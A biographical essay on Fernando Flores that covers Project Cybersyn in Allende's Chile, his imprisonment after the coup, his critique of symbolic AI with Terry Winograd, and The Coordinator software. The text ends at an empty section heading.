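# Fernando Flores: Chilean minister, prisoner, Berkeley philosopher, consultant and senator

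## Engineer and minister in Allende's Chile, 1943–1973

Carlos Fernando Flores Labra (born in Talca, Chile, on 9 January 1943) is a Chilean engineer, businessman and politician who served as a minister under President Salvador Allende and later as a senator. He has a place in the history of artificial intelligence because of *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote in California with the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In it they attacked symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by giving a computer explicit representations and rules. More than a decade earlier, Flores had introduced a computer to help run Chile's nationalised industry.

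### From Talca to the state development corporation

Flores grew up in the provinces. His father worked on the railways and was often away, and his mother, whom he admired greatly, ran a lumber business. Bernardo Andrews, a friend from his student days, gave these details in The Santiago Boys' *Bernardo Andrews*, an October 2022 interview. Both men moved to Santiago around March 1959 to study engineering at the Catholic University, where Flores chose industrial engineering in his fourth year. He finished his courses in 1963 or 1964 but received his professional title only in 1970, because it required a thesis and he was already working. Andrews suspects that Flores eventually wrote the thesis because he needed a degree for a political career. It dealt more with the sociology of industrial management than with engineering.

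Flores had married while still a student and needed an income. In 1962 the head of Chile's steel industry had hired SIGMA, a consultancy led by the Englishman Stafford Beer that applied operations research (the mathematical modelling of practical decisions, much of it developed by the Allied forces in the Second World War) to business. Beer sent a team but did not go himself. The work spread from steel to the railways, and the team took on students to help. Flores was one of them, according to *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014) by the historian of technology Eden Medina, whose research is the fullest guide to this part of his life. Andrews remembers that the firm hired Flores without the usual qualifications, on condition that it could dismiss him if he did no better than an engineer. Faced with a railway problem, he searched directories and made hundreds of telephone calls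 until he had an answer.

Around 1966 Flores worked on transport planning at the Ministry of Public Works. His knowledge of operations research also earned him a teaching post at the Catholic University, where he became head of engineering at 27. He set up study groups with colleagues and younger engineers on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. They read Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who had named the field, and Beer, who had applied it to management.

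Flores left the Christian Democrats in 1969 with a group of young intellectuals to found MAPU, a small party that joined Popular Unity, the coalition of left-wing parties behind Allende. Allende won the presidency in 1970 by 1.3 percentage points and promised to bring in socialism by constitutional means, starting with nationalisation. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over the major mining companies and 68 other important firms. Much of this was unplanned. Workers seized some factories on their own initiative, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year were on the government's original list. The government replaced the old managers with its own, known as interventors, and divided the posts among the coalition parties whether or not each party had enough competent people to fill them.

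CORFO, the state development corporation, was responsible for the nationalised firms. The government made Flores, then 28, CORFO's general technical manager. This was the third-highest post in the corporation, the highest that MAPU held there, and the one closest to the daily running of the factories. From March 1971 he also presided over INTEC, the state technology institute, which later supplied him with staff and money.

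On 13 July 1971 Flores wrote to Beer that he knew his work and was now in a position to apply "scientific views on management and organization" on a national scale. Beer offered to drop any of his existing contracts to take part, adding, "I believe your country is really going to do it." A month later they met at the Athenaeum, a London club. Flores had little English and Beer no Spanish, so they spoke in a mixture of French, English and Latin.

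Beer, who charged 500 dollars a day, reached Santiago on 4 November 1971. Flores had already picked a small team, mostly from among his friends. Eight days after arriving, Beer explained the plan to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed the biological comparisons easily. Allende insisted that the system be decentralising and anti-bureaucratic and that workers take part in it. When Beer reached the top of the diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people." This story rests mainly on Beer's memory, but the interpreter Roberto Cañete confirmed it to Medina in 2003 (Medina 2012, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*).

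### The design of Project Cybersyn

The plan became Project Cybersyn, a system for monitoring state industry by telex and computer. The name joins "cybernetics" and "synergy"; in Spanish it was Synco. Its layout followed Beer's "viable system model", which he had based on the human nervous system and believed to fit any organisation able to survive. The model has five levels, and the lowest consists of the units that do the work. The second carries information among them and upwards, the third manages daily operations, the fourth plans ahead, and the fifth sets the general direction. The lower three are meant to handle ordinary matters, so that only problems they cannot solve reach the upper two. Beer thought the pattern repeated at every scale, with the factory inside the firm, the firm inside its branch of industry and the branch inside CORFO.

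Engineers from CORFO and INTEC began by visiting a plant, where they talked to managers and workers, drew a flow diagram of production and chose about five quantities to watch, each with a range of acceptable values. The quantities might include energy use or the consumption of a raw material. One was the share of workers absent that day, which the team took as a measure of "social unease".

The figures then had to reach Santiago. Chile had fewer than fifty computers in 1968, and the state computing company, ECOM, could spare time on only one of its large machines for the project. The team therefore used telex machines, teleprinters that send typed messages over telephone lines or radio links, instead of putting computers in factories. The state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. Each firm sent its numbers once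 a day, although Beer's early reports had described control in real time, and the staff had trouble getting factory managers to remember to send them.

At ECOM, a suite of programs called Cyberstride compared each new figure with its normal range and discarded the unremarkable ones. The programs also used Bayesian forecasting, a statistical method that revises its estimates with each new observation, to detect emerging problems by classifying odd figures as blips, sudden lasting shifts or the start of trends. The consultants Arthur Andersen wrote a provisional version in London, while a Chilean group under Isaquino Benadof, ECOM's head of research and development, worked on the permanent one.

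A figure out of range set off an alert, which Beer called an "algedonic" signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. The alert was to go first only to the firm's interventor, who had a set time to correct the problem as he saw fit. If he failed, it went up to the committee for that branch of industry, such as textiles or steel, and then to CORFO's general management. A longer grace period gave the factory more independence but delayed intervention by its superiors. Beer called choosing its length "designing freedom".

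The hardest cases would go to the operations room, where senior officials would sit in seven fibreglass chairs, facing inwards, with screens on the walls around them, and decide whether to move resources or change the plan. Buttons in the armrests called up charts and photographs of production, which slide projectors showed on the screens from behind. The designers left out keyboards because they assumed that the men in the chairs could not type. Beer also hoped that big buttons would one day let committees of workers use the room. An economic simulator, CHECO, was meant to let the same officials test a policy before adopting it.

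### What ran, and the strike of October 1972

The telex network was the only part of this design in regular use. Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, and Beer cabled a colleague in delight that it worked. The project's notes set out a plan for thirty firms on line by August 1972, and by May 1973 the figure was to be over a hundred, or 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries. The simulator never left the experimental stage. Its first results did not match the national statistics, which Beer's team blamed on the delay in the statistics. A prototype of the operations room was ready at the end of December 1972, but it had very limited functions and nobody governed from it.

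People in the factories may have noticed little of the computer system. *The State Machine* (Medina, 2005) reports that Vicente Poblete, who had managed the Yarur textile mill, one of the first plants on the network, remembered a good deal about Yarur but nothing about the system. He was an old man by 2003 and had spent 744 days in a prison camp, so his forgetting proves little by itself. Benadof's recollection is stronger evidence. He recalled that his office received data from the firms every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to the control room at CORFO without telling the interventors. If he is right, warnings bypassed the interventors, who under Beer's plan should have had the first chance to act on them.

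The network proved useful in an emergency its designers had not planned for. In October 1972 some 40,000 truck owners, with substantial American funding, stopped work to protest against the government. They blocked roads and refused to carry food, fuel and raw materials, and business associations joined in by locking out their workers. Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for the president, the cabinet, the leaders of the coalition parties and the trade union federation. He set up specialised centres around it, connected by telex, for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. CORFO's telex room, with twenty machines running at once, handled industry.

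Beer estimated that the lines carried about 2,000 messages a day. A factory short of fuel could report it, and the centre could find another with fuel to spare, a truck to carry it and a road that was still open. Gustavo Silva, who ran energy matters at CORFO, credited the network with making it possible to coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the strike's effects. People who used the telex during those weeks, inside the project and outside it, agree that it helped the government survive, but they have the most reason to think so, and we can't know what would have happened without it. But Flores says "Forget technology" of the command centres, in a passage of Medina's book that rhatto excerpts in *Adds Cybernetics Revolutionaries book summary*, and argues that what counted was a network of "normal people". Medina accepts the point but finds it too simple, since those people relied on the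 telex, and on a secret telephone network of 84 numbers, to learn what was happening and to send out orders.

CORFO began to compile a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks, a benefit that lasted beyond the strike. A messenger carried the report to the palace. Its figures were a few days old, compared with six months under the earlier way of collecting statistics.

### The argument about control

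Critics at the time saw the system as sinister. On 7 January 1973 the London *Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and falsely described a secret system for controlling the entire economy. The Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* told its readers that Popular Unity was controlling them by computer, and asked whether the computers had studied the queues and the black market.

The systems theorist Werner Ulrich made a more careful objection in *A Critique of Pure Cybernetic Reason* (1981), arguing that the design served control from above, whatever its creators intended. Beer's model shows how an organisation can hold to a purpose, but it leaves the choice of purpose to whoever occupies the top level. It treats workers as parts to be kept in balance and gives them no say in that choice.

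In answer, Beer rejected the usual sense of control, domination, as crude and impractical. He took from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby the principle that a regulator needs at least as many possible responses as the thing it regulates has possible states. No ministry has enough responses to match a whole economy, so Beer thought it should let the parts adjust to one another and step in only when one endangered the rest. Medina broadly sides with Beer and calls the charges of authoritarianism to some extent ill-informed. Beer also wanted workers to build the models of their own factories, because he thought nobody knew a plant better than a man who had spent his life in it.

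This answers the newspapers well but Ulrich only in part. Freedom to adjust within limits does not include a say in setting them. Under Beer's plan, technicians set the grace periods and a state-appointed interventor headed each firm. The training meant to bring in workers' committees had barely begun. Allende asked Beer for decentralisation, yet he had told the French writer Régis Debray that firms would have to follow production plans fixed by the government. The one time the network mattered, it carried reports up to a command centre and orders back down, though this was in an emergency and factories also used it to help one another.

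### In the cabinet

Flores had by then served as an undersecretary, and the strike made him a minister. Allende appointed him minister of economy at the start of November 1972, as the stoppage ended; Flores himself later put the appointment down to his work during those weeks. He held the post for under two months. On 29 December 1972 he moved to the finance ministry, where he stayed until 9 August 1973, and from that day until the coup of 11 September he was secretary general of government. (A profile of Winograd in the magazine *strategy+business* has him as finance minister in 1970, two years too early.)

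On 30 December, his second day at finance, he took Allende and General Carlos Prats, the interior minister, to see the operations room. The president sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button. But Flores was already losing faith in Cybersyn. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, he still thought it useful, but believed it could do nothing about runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or the danger of violence. The strike had instead convinced Beer that cybernetics should be extended from production to distribution and consumption. The two men drifted apart. Early in 1973 Beer complained that their relationship, which had gone wonderfully when Flores was an undersecretary, had almost completely collapsed.

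The evidence suggests that Flores changed his mind because he had too much to do as a minister and had seen that better information about a shortage did not produce foreign currency or settle a political conflict. It does not show that his later philosophy already influenced him. Andrews does, however, recall a conversation with him from the CORFO years about how hard it was to classify what people actually do at work, a question Flores returned to in the software he developed in the United States.

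The opposition staged a second truckers' strike in August 1973. The government again used the telex network, which showed which trucks were available and which roads were clear but could not protect the drivers. Attacks on trucks, buses and trains continued, and by the middle of the month twenty people had died. Flores, who was thirty, was now secretary general and responsible for the government's communications inside the country and abroad. Andrews remembers that when they discussed a military coup that year, Flores thought one was inevitable but could not tell when it would come.

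On 8 September Allende asked the Cybersyn team to move the operations room into La Moneda, the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces rose against him. Flores was in La Moneda with Allende, who made his last radio broadcast shortly after nine. By noon fighter jets were firing rockets at the building. Allende sent Flores to the defence ministry to negotiate with the commanders, together with Daniel Vergara, the undersecretary of the interior, and Osvaldo Puccio, Allende's private secretary. The officers arrested all three. Allende was dead by two o'clock. Flores remained a prisoner for three years.

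The new rulers questioned members of the team that had built the computer system, and even computer specialists who had never worked on it, but then lost interest. One soldier stabbed the slides for the operations room one by one with a knife. Within two years the military government had decided to sell most of the nationalised firms, so the system for managing them no longer had a purpose.

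## Prison, Stanford and Berkeley, 1973–1986

### Dawson Island and Ritoque

Within days of the coup the junta sent Flores to Dawson Island, at the southern tip of Chile, with about thirty other senior figures of the fallen government. Soldiers flew them to Punta Arenas in handcuffs and took them on by barge, without winter clothes. On the way a guard's rifle went off and the bullet hit Daniel Vergara in the hand. Vergara had gone with Flores to negotiate on the day of the coup. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Status of Human Rights in Chile* reproduces the prisoners' taped account of the island. They washed their cooking utensils in a ditch that had already run through another camp's latrines, and at first they lived on lentil soup. They put up 16 to 18 kilometres of telephone line, ran with sacks of gravel on their shoulders and dug peat that nobody used. The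 men lost an average of 10 to 12 kilos each.

By July 1974 the military had moved the group through barracks in Santiago to Ritoque, a former public beach resort near an air base north of Valparaíso. Members of the commission visited on 27 July and recorded Flores in Barracks C with Vergara and the Communist leader Luis Corvalán. Conditions were milder there, and the men slept four to a room, could receive newspapers and saw their families at weekends. But guards with machine guns manned the watchtowers, and the prisoners said that the guards practised for an attack on the camp, with killing the inmates as the main step of the drill. Many of the men had faced questions only about their property and taxes.

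Accounts of how the military treated Flores differ. *Fernando Flores wants to make you an offer*, a 2009 profile in strategy+business, repeats stories that he was brutally tortured, that guards walked him to a firing squad three times and then returned him to his cell, and that a high-ranking officer kept him alive hoping he would serve the new government. The profile cites no witness for any of these stories, and Flores volunteers little about those years. His wife, Gloria, told the magazine, "He was not tortured, not physically," but added that every day of the confinement was a torture for him and the family. She denied only physical torture, so her account does not rule out the walks to the firing squad. One prisoner at Ritoque told the commission that companions of his had been tortured, but he did not name Flores.

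It is also unclear how long the family went without news. strategy+business reports that Gloria and the five children heard nothing from or about Flores for nine months. The men at Ritoque remembered spending about two months on Dawson before letters from home arrived, though that may not have been true of every prisoner.

### What he read

Prison turned Flores towards philosophy. As the guards relaxed, his wife and friends smuggled books in to him. His friend Bernardo Andrews told The Santiago Boys that he sent books to Ritoque, knowing the risk. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana also smuggled books in, according to *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (strategy+business, 2017).

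Flores read the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people understand the world first by acting in it and only afterwards by thinking about it. A carpenter at work attends to the joint and hardly notices the hammer. If the head comes loose, the carpenter starts to notice the hammer as an object with a handle, a weight and a fault. Flores and Winograd later called such an interruption a breakdown. Which objects and properties a person notices in a breakdown depends on what that person was trying to do.

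Maturana and his colleague Francisco Varela defined a living thing as a system that keeps producing its own parts. A cell rebuilds the molecular machinery that it uses to rebuild itself, whereas an engineer has to assemble a clock or a computer. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. On their account, an event in the surroundings can trigger a change in an organism, but the organism's structure determines what that change is, so perception does not copy an outside world into the head. Flores has drawn the stronger conclusion that there is no objective reality, because the nervous system cannot tell reality from perception. This does not follow, because an animal with no picture of a cliff in its brain can still fall off the cliff.

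His third subject was language. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that people often do something by speaking, as when a starter begins a race by shouting "Go!" John Searle, a former student of Austin's who taught at Berkeley, developed this into a general theory of speech acts. A promise, for instance, has to concern something the speaker will do, and it creates an obligation to do it. People can use the same words for different acts. "The report isn't here yet" may be news, a complaint or a request to hurry, and the listener has to know the situation to tell which.

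According to strategy+business, Flores read Heidegger, Maturana, Varela, Searle and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas in prison. Austin is not on the magazine's list, so Flores may have known his ideas only through Searle at that point. The list comes from a profile published more than thirty years later, but later events in California broadly support it. Varela knew where Flores was working before Winograd had heard of Flores, and Flores was soon giving Winograd philosophy to read. In California, Flores spent time with Searle, received guidance from a leading Heidegger scholar, and saw artificial intelligence and networked office computers up close for the first time.

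### Release, and a post at Stanford

The San Francisco chapter of Amnesty International adopted Flores as a prisoner of conscience. The Chilean government would release him only if he had a job waiting abroad, and Stanford provided one in 1976. Two professors in its computer science department, Robert Floyd and George Dantzig, had grants for work close enough to what Flores had done before entering government that they could use them to create a research associate post with no particular duties. Winograd gave this account in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002). The magazine *strategy+business* adds that an Amnesty member with ties to Stanford helped create the post, and that it was for one year.

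Winograd worked in the same department but did not know Flores was there. When Varela asked him at a meeting elsewhere how Flores was, Winograd answered, "Fernando who?" He said that he went to all the faculty meetings and there was no such person. When he got back, he checked and found that Flores was in the department. Flores had been spending his time finding his way around California and getting to know his family again.

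Winograd was then one of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence. Between 1968 and 1970, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he had written SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table, moved them on request and explained its moves. Hubert Dreyfus, the Heidegger scholar at Berkeley, had attacked SHRDLU and similar programs for lacking the common sense of a four-year-old. Winograd's next project, a computer language for representing knowledge, had gone poorly, partly because the machines were too weak. He may have been more willing than most of his colleagues to hear that something was wrong with their approach.

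Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science and told him to read it. They decided to write a paper about it, which grew into a monograph and then into *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. Winograd called Flores probably the most intellectual person he had ever known, someone who "can read six philosophy books before breakfast". He introduced Flores to Searle and Dreyfus, and Winograd and Flores joined informal lunches that the two philosophers led at Berkeley. Winograd also took Flores to the research institute SRI International and to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where engineers were developing local networks and graphical screens. Flores remembers sensing that the people there were doing something fundamental but "were wrong about computers and communication".

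### The dissertation

Flores stayed only a short time at Stanford. With help from Dreyfus he entered the graduate programme in interdisciplinary studies at Berkeley, where he was a doctoral student and not a professor. Winograd sat on his committee, though he told Vendelø that there was never any question who was leading and who was following. (Winograd also believed that Flores had broken off a doctorate in Chile to go into politics. Andrews mentions only his engineering title.)

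*Management and Communication in the Office of the Future*, Flores's 1982 dissertation, argues that office work consists of commitments rather than information. Flores looked at what people do when they send each other documents and figures: they ask for things, offer them, promise them by a certain day, and declare them finished or cancelled. A stock figure matters because somebody has promised to keep the shelves full. The telex messages of October 1972 fit this description well, since a factory that reported a lack of fuel was asking for some, and another person had to agree to send it.

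Computers in an office should therefore help people see who has promised what to whom, and by when. Flores later built a program, The Coordinator, on this idea. His dissertation added an account of what people would be doing when they sent one another messages over networks. He had already visited laboratories that had such networks, although strategy+business presents the dissertation as a forecast of large numbers of people communicating over them, and notes that 3Com's first Ethernet adaptor for personal computers was still a year away. Flores had also telephoned Andrews to say he had found an answer to the question about communication they had discussed in the Allende years.

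### *Understanding Computers and Cognition*

Winograd and Flores's *Understanding Computers and Cognition* took about ten years. Ablex published it in 1986 and Addison-Wesley published a paperback in 1987, and it was translated into Italian, Spanish, German, French and Japanese, according to Winograd's *Curriculum Vitae*. In the preface, Winograd and Flores call it a book about the design of computer technology, although it deals with the nature of human existence as well as office automation.

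They criticize what they call the rationalistic tradition, the assumption that thinking consists of manipulating explicit representations of the world by logical rules. A person who works this way lists the objects in a situation and their properties, finds general rules that cover them, and deduces what to do. Symbolic AI researchers built on this assumption, reasoning that a computer with the right symbols and rules would think.

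People do sometimes reason like this, but in the book's account such reasoning comes after a breakdown has made someone stop and look, and it depends on a background of habits, concerns and shared history that nobody has spelled out. Winograd and Flores also reject the opposite view, solipsism, in which each mind is shut up with its own ideas. They treat it as one more product of the long philosophical effort to connect a mental domain with a physical one. Following Heidegger, they deny that the two were ever separate. This position is more careful than Flores's later remarks about reality.

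SHRDLU illustrates what this implies for machines. Before the program could converse, Winograd had to decide that its world contained blocks, pyramids and boxes, that these had colours and sizes, and that one could support another. The program correctly answered that a table cannot pick up blocks, but nothing could arise in its world that he had not provided for. A person whose tower keeps falling may notice a draught or an uneven floor and start to think in new terms, whereas SHRDLU had only Winograd's terms and no activity of its own whose failure could lead it to others. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the MIT laboratory, expected a computer with enough memory and processing power to master many such small worlds. If Winograd and Flores are right, that computer would have more of other people's terms but still no understanding. They concluded that "one cannot construct machines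 that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior".

An obvious difficulty is that programs do things their designers never foresaw. The book discusses "display hacks", programs that treated the contents of a computer's memory as positions on a screen and unexpectedly produced regular figures, some with circles, though no part of the program had anything to do with circles. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, highlight the book's answer that an observer may say afterwards that the program draws a circle, but the circle belongs to the observer's description and played no part in how the program works.

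Winograd and Flores also argued that a computer cannot make a commitment. Someone who says "I'll send it on Friday" gives others a reason to count on it and a right to complain if it doesn't arrive. A computer can print the sentence, but the obligation falls on the people who designed the machine or put it to use. They therefore advised designers to stop trying to build artificial conversation partners and instead make tools that help people manage their commitments to one another. A good tool, like a hammer, goes unnoticed while the work runs smoothly, and its designer has to anticipate where the work will break down.

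Flores brought most of the philosophy to the book. According to the magazine, he had read Heidegger, Maturana and Searle before he met Winograd, and the theory of work as commitment is the thesis of his dissertation. Winograd contributed the insider's criticism of AI. In 2000 he told Vendelø that he had used the book to criticise Minsky's faith that human intelligence is similar in nature to the programs AI researchers write. He had also credited his conversations with Dreyfus with turning him away from the field. He described the book's closing advice on design as an "open promissory note", and said that it led him to study how people and computers interact.

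### The reviews, and the argument today

Stanford's AI laboratory, founded by John McCarthy, was a world leader in the approach that the book attacked. Reid Hoffman, a student of Winograd's who later co-founded LinkedIn, told strategy+business that McCarthy thought Winograd had "gone off the deep end". William Clancey wrote one of the friendly reviews, subtitled "a favorable interpretation", and Winograd and Flores quoted approvingly his verdict that the book was "anti-illusion, not anti-technology".

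In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed several reviews of the book and a reply by its authors. One serious objection was that the book never defines the rationalistic tradition precisely. Without a definition, a researcher cannot tell whether the criticism applies to a given program, and critics of the tradition can count any failure in AI as support. *On understanding computers and cognition*, a set of language-model-edited study notes on the reply, gives the authors' answer. A tradition, they wrote, is a shared history that people take part in without choosing it, and it would be "foolish to ignore the power of this particular tradition" because it lacked an exact definition. They also denied that anyone could write out a person's background as a set of beliefs, desires and dispositions. This defence is reasonable for a piece of intellectual history but weaker for a claim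 about what machines can never do, because anyone making such a claim has to specify which machines it covers.

The claim about behaviour no longer holds. Language models now converse fluently on subjects that no programmer laid out for them, and because they learn from data, the premise that a program holds only its designers' representations does not apply to them. Winograd partly anticipated this in 2000, when he pointed out that dictation software had reached accuracies of up to 90 per cent through statistics, without the logical understanding that some researchers had thought necessary. He also accepted that the brain is a mechanical system, though he thought AI was much further away than its proponents did. The point about commitment has held up better, since customers still expect a company to pay a refund that its chatbot promises. Bishop and Nasuto defend the rest as a claim about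 meaning and consciousness rather than behaviour. They argue that a computation has meaning only through the way people use it, so the same program could play chess or run the coloured lights in an art installation. A circuit that gives out five volts only when both its inputs are at five volts computes "and" if five volts stands for true, and "or" if it stands for false. They conclude that computation alone cannot produce understanding or consciousness, and that consciousness depends on the kind of self-maintaining physical organisation found in living things, which they do not rule out in an artificial system. Fluent conversation cannot refute this argument, but the argument does not save the 1986 prediction about behaviour. Bishop and Nasuto also concede that a system has fewer possible interpretations as it grows more complex, so the example of a single circuit proves less about a large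 language model than about the circuit.

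## Software, courses and consulting, from the late 1970s to 2000

While still a doctoral student, Flores began teaching business people that work consists of commitments. Over the next twenty years he sold the idea as a workshop, a three-year course, office software and consulting, which was the most profitable.

### Hermenet, Logonet and Action Technologies

Flores's first business partner was Werner Erhard, who had created est (Erhard Seminars Training), one of the most famous self-improvement programmes of 1970s America. *The Return of Werner Erhard, Father of Self-Help* describes est sessions in which people talked about themselves in front of the group and applauded one another, while the trainer confronted them, swore at them and denied them bathroom breaks. Erhard hired Flores to run workshops for his office staff, and the two then became partners in Hermenet, a company that offered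 a workshop called "Communication for Action".

Sources differ on which venture Erhard financed. Bernardo Andrews told The Santiago Boys that Erhard financed Hermenet, whereas strategy+business lists him as an early investor in Action Technologies, Flores's software company, and does not mention Hermenet. Erhard could have backed both companies, but each claim has a single source and neither includes an amount.

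The partnership was short. Erhard worked ideas about speech acts into the Forum, the programme that succeeded est, while Flores moved on to longer courses of his own. Andrews says that Flores admired Erhard's work and never felt embarrassed by the association, though he had some private worries about Erhard's behaviour. But *Cybersyn In Silicon Valley*, the notes to an episode of the Santiago Boys podcast, calls the connection a thorn and mentions a 1982 film about Erhard in which Flores appears.

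Flores's own school, Logonet, taught what he called ontological design, by which he meant changing what people can do by changing how they speak, listen and make commitments. Its students were business professionals who attended part-time for three years, and about 2,000 graduated over a decade. The fees helped put Flores's five children through the University of California. Andrews, whose company in Chile had gone bankrupt, spent a month with Flores in California in 1982 and later worked for him there for several years, planning communication courses that they could take to Chile.

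Flores also started Action Technologies, with Winograd, to turn the thesis of his own dissertation into software. One of its programmers was James Gosling, who later created the Java programming language. Both companies were running by December 1986, when Winograd (1986) told a conference in Austin that their staff had helped to develop the theory. The companies shared a street address in Emeryville, next to Berkeley.

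### The conversation for action

The software rested on a model of how people get things done by talking, which Winograd (1987) sets out in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*. A conversation for action begins when one person asks another for something. Both understand the request to have "conditions of satisfaction", meaning whatever would count as fulfilling it. From then on, each has only a few moves to choose from.

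| State of the conversation | Moves open to the person who asked | Moves open to the person asked |
|---|---|---|
| Request made | Withdraw the request | Promise, decline or make a counteroffer |
| Counteroffer made | Accept it, make another or cancel the request | Back out |
| Promise made | Change the terms or cancel the request | Report that the work is done, change the terms or cancel the promise |
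| Work reported as done | Declare satisfaction, or reject the report and so put the promise back in force | Change the terms or back out |

Suppose a manager asks an analyst on Monday for a sales report by Friday. The analyst makes a counteroffer of national figures on Friday and regional ones the following Tuesday. The manager accepts, and the analyst has made a promise. On Friday the analyst reports that the national figures are ready, but the manager rejects the report because it leaves out returned goods, so the promise is in force again. The analyst adds the returns and reports again. After the regional figures arrive on Tuesday, the manager declares the request satisfied, and the conversation is over. It would also have been over if the analyst had fallen ill on Wednesday and cancelled, because although the manager would have had no report, neither would have been waiting for the other.

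The dispute about returned goods is typical, because the conditions of satisfaction exist only in what the two people understand, which may differ. The model covers only the acts by which people tell each other what to expect, not the calculation of figures. Those acts can be written or implied. A doctor who writes a treatment on a patient's form has made a request to the nurse, and a manager who says "You're hired" has in effect asked the new employee to come to work every morning.

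### The Coordinator

Action Technologies released The Coordinator in the mid-1980s. Its menu replaced the usual command for writing a new message with "Request", "Offer" and "Declare an opening", which was for exploring ideas without yet asking for anything. A manager who chose "Request" filled in the recipient, the people to copy, a keyword that grouped related conversations and a short heading. The program then displayed the prompt "What is your request?" and accepted any text without trying to interpret it, so colleagues who often ate together could arrange lunch by writing "Noon?"

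The person making a request could then set three optional dates: one for the reply, one for the finished work and one for a reminder. *Computer Systems and the Design of Organizational Interaction* (Flores, Graves and colleagues, 1988) explains the reply date with the example of a financial report that someone needs for a meeting on Thursday. If the answer is no, it has to come early enough for that person to find the figures elsewhere.

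The analyst in the example would have opened the request, selected "Answer" and seen a menu with "Promise", "Counter-offer", "Decline" and "Report-completion". Other choices, such as sending a free-form comment or committing to say by a certain day whether the work was possible, left the state of the conversation unchanged. Choosing "Promise" produced the sentence "I promise to do as you request". Surprisingly often, users sent such ready-made messages without adding a word. Once the analyst had promised, "Decline" disappeared from the menu, and the analyst could then report completion, cancel, or cancel and make a new promise.

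These labels let the program track commitments without understanding English. Users could list the promises they had made, the requests still awaiting a reply and everything due on a given day. The dates could appear in the user's calendar, and finished conversations dropped out of view. Winograd and Flores's book had recommended this kind of tool.

By 1987 The Coordinator ran on personal computers, so the price of workstations did not limit its spread. Winograd describes a product for IBM PC-XT and AT compatibles, and Flores and his co-authors refer to "widespread commercial use on personal computers". According to strategy+business, the program at first ran only on Sun Microsystems workstations, which cost too much for it to spread widely. An early version may have run on Sun machines, but neither article from the time mentions Sun.

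A more likely obstacle was that some people disliked using it. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that new users found the program regimented. They point out that anyone could send a free-form message, but admit this does not fully answer the complaint. Once a "Request" label exists, a message without it seems to ask for nothing, and a user can no longer hint at a request to see how a colleague reacts. The label could also sound unfriendly. Programmers adapting the software for Italy were told to avoid the word because "Only the government requests."

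Some critics called The Coordinator "missionary software", imposed on staff by outsiders with a doctrine. Flores and his co-authors preferred the term "educational software", and argued that unwilling staff would ignore or subvert any program meant to convert them. They found that The Coordinator worked best where people felt secure in their positions and could refuse a request without fear.

### Suchman's criticism and Winograd's reply

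Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, took the complaint about regimentation much further. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), she argued that software built on speech act theory brings with it "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions".

Suchman drew on researchers who analyse recordings of real conversations and have found that what a speaker means often takes shape while the listener is reacting. A remark may therefore not have a single fixed purpose to label, so a computer cannot sort remarks reliably. The Coordinator avoids this problem by making workers sort their own. They have to describe what they are doing in categories that other people chose, and the program keeps a record that others in the organisation can later use to hold them to account. Suchman compared this with the drill that 18th-century armies used to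 train soldiers' bodies, as described in Michel Foucault's history of discipline. As a counterexample, she cited the sociologist Harvey Sacks's study of teenagers who called themselves "hotrodders". The teenagers had invented the category and decided for themselves who belonged to it.

Suchman also noticed that Flores and his co-authors promised to calm panicked and confused workplaces, yet reported the most success in workplaces where authority was already settled. She concluded that the program helps reproduce an existing order. Field studies had found that people used some features and ignored others. This suggested to her that those who liked the program did so because they could adapt it, not because its theory was right.

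In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied that nobody had offered the theory as a full account of human conversation. He compared it to a notation for dance, which does not stop anyone from studying dance in other ways. He argued mainly by analogy with bookkeeping. His grandfather had run a small business out of his pocket, taking money out when he bought something and putting it in when he made a sale. As the business grew, he needed written accounts, and firms that deal with each other need accounts of the same form. Winograd thought that an organisation with thousands of people in many countries likewise needs a shared way of recording promises.

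He conceded three points to Suchman. Explicit labels suit some workplaces better than others, and they had done far better in handling engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. The people whose work a system represents have to take part in designing it. It is also dangerous to believe that any such representation captures what matters to them. (Flores did not sign this reply. The Santiago Boys' episode notes present a 1987 article by Winograd and Flores as their answer to The Coordinator's critics, but that article came out six years before Suchman's paper, and Vendelø lists it as a "Response to Reviews" of their book.)

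The comparison with bookkeeping explains why a large firm might want such records, but not who benefits from them. A ledger records money that has changed hands, whereas The Coordinator recorded what people had agreed to do, and an employee who cannot safely refuse has not really agreed. Winograd's own 1987 article describes a Norwegian hospital ward where nurses had a reason to leave their mistakes out of patients' files, because patients might sue and the hospital might punish the nurses. Office workers who expect a superior to count their broken promises have a similar reason to promise as little as possible. Suchman's objection is therefore strong where workers fear their superiors and much weaker where they can say no, which is close to what Flores and his co-authors had found. She did not show that The Coordinator had tightened control anywhere, and Winograd gave no figures for its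 successes.

*Two Decades Of The Language-Action Perspective*, a retrospective, acknowledges that the approach had "a slightly rationalistic bias", although its inventors had written a book against the rationalistic tradition. Action Technologies moved towards work where labels had caused the least trouble. By the early 1990s it was selling tools for regular procedures such as hiring, in which documents pass from desk to desk in a known order. Flores gradually withdrew from the company but kept a small stake.

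### Business Design Associates

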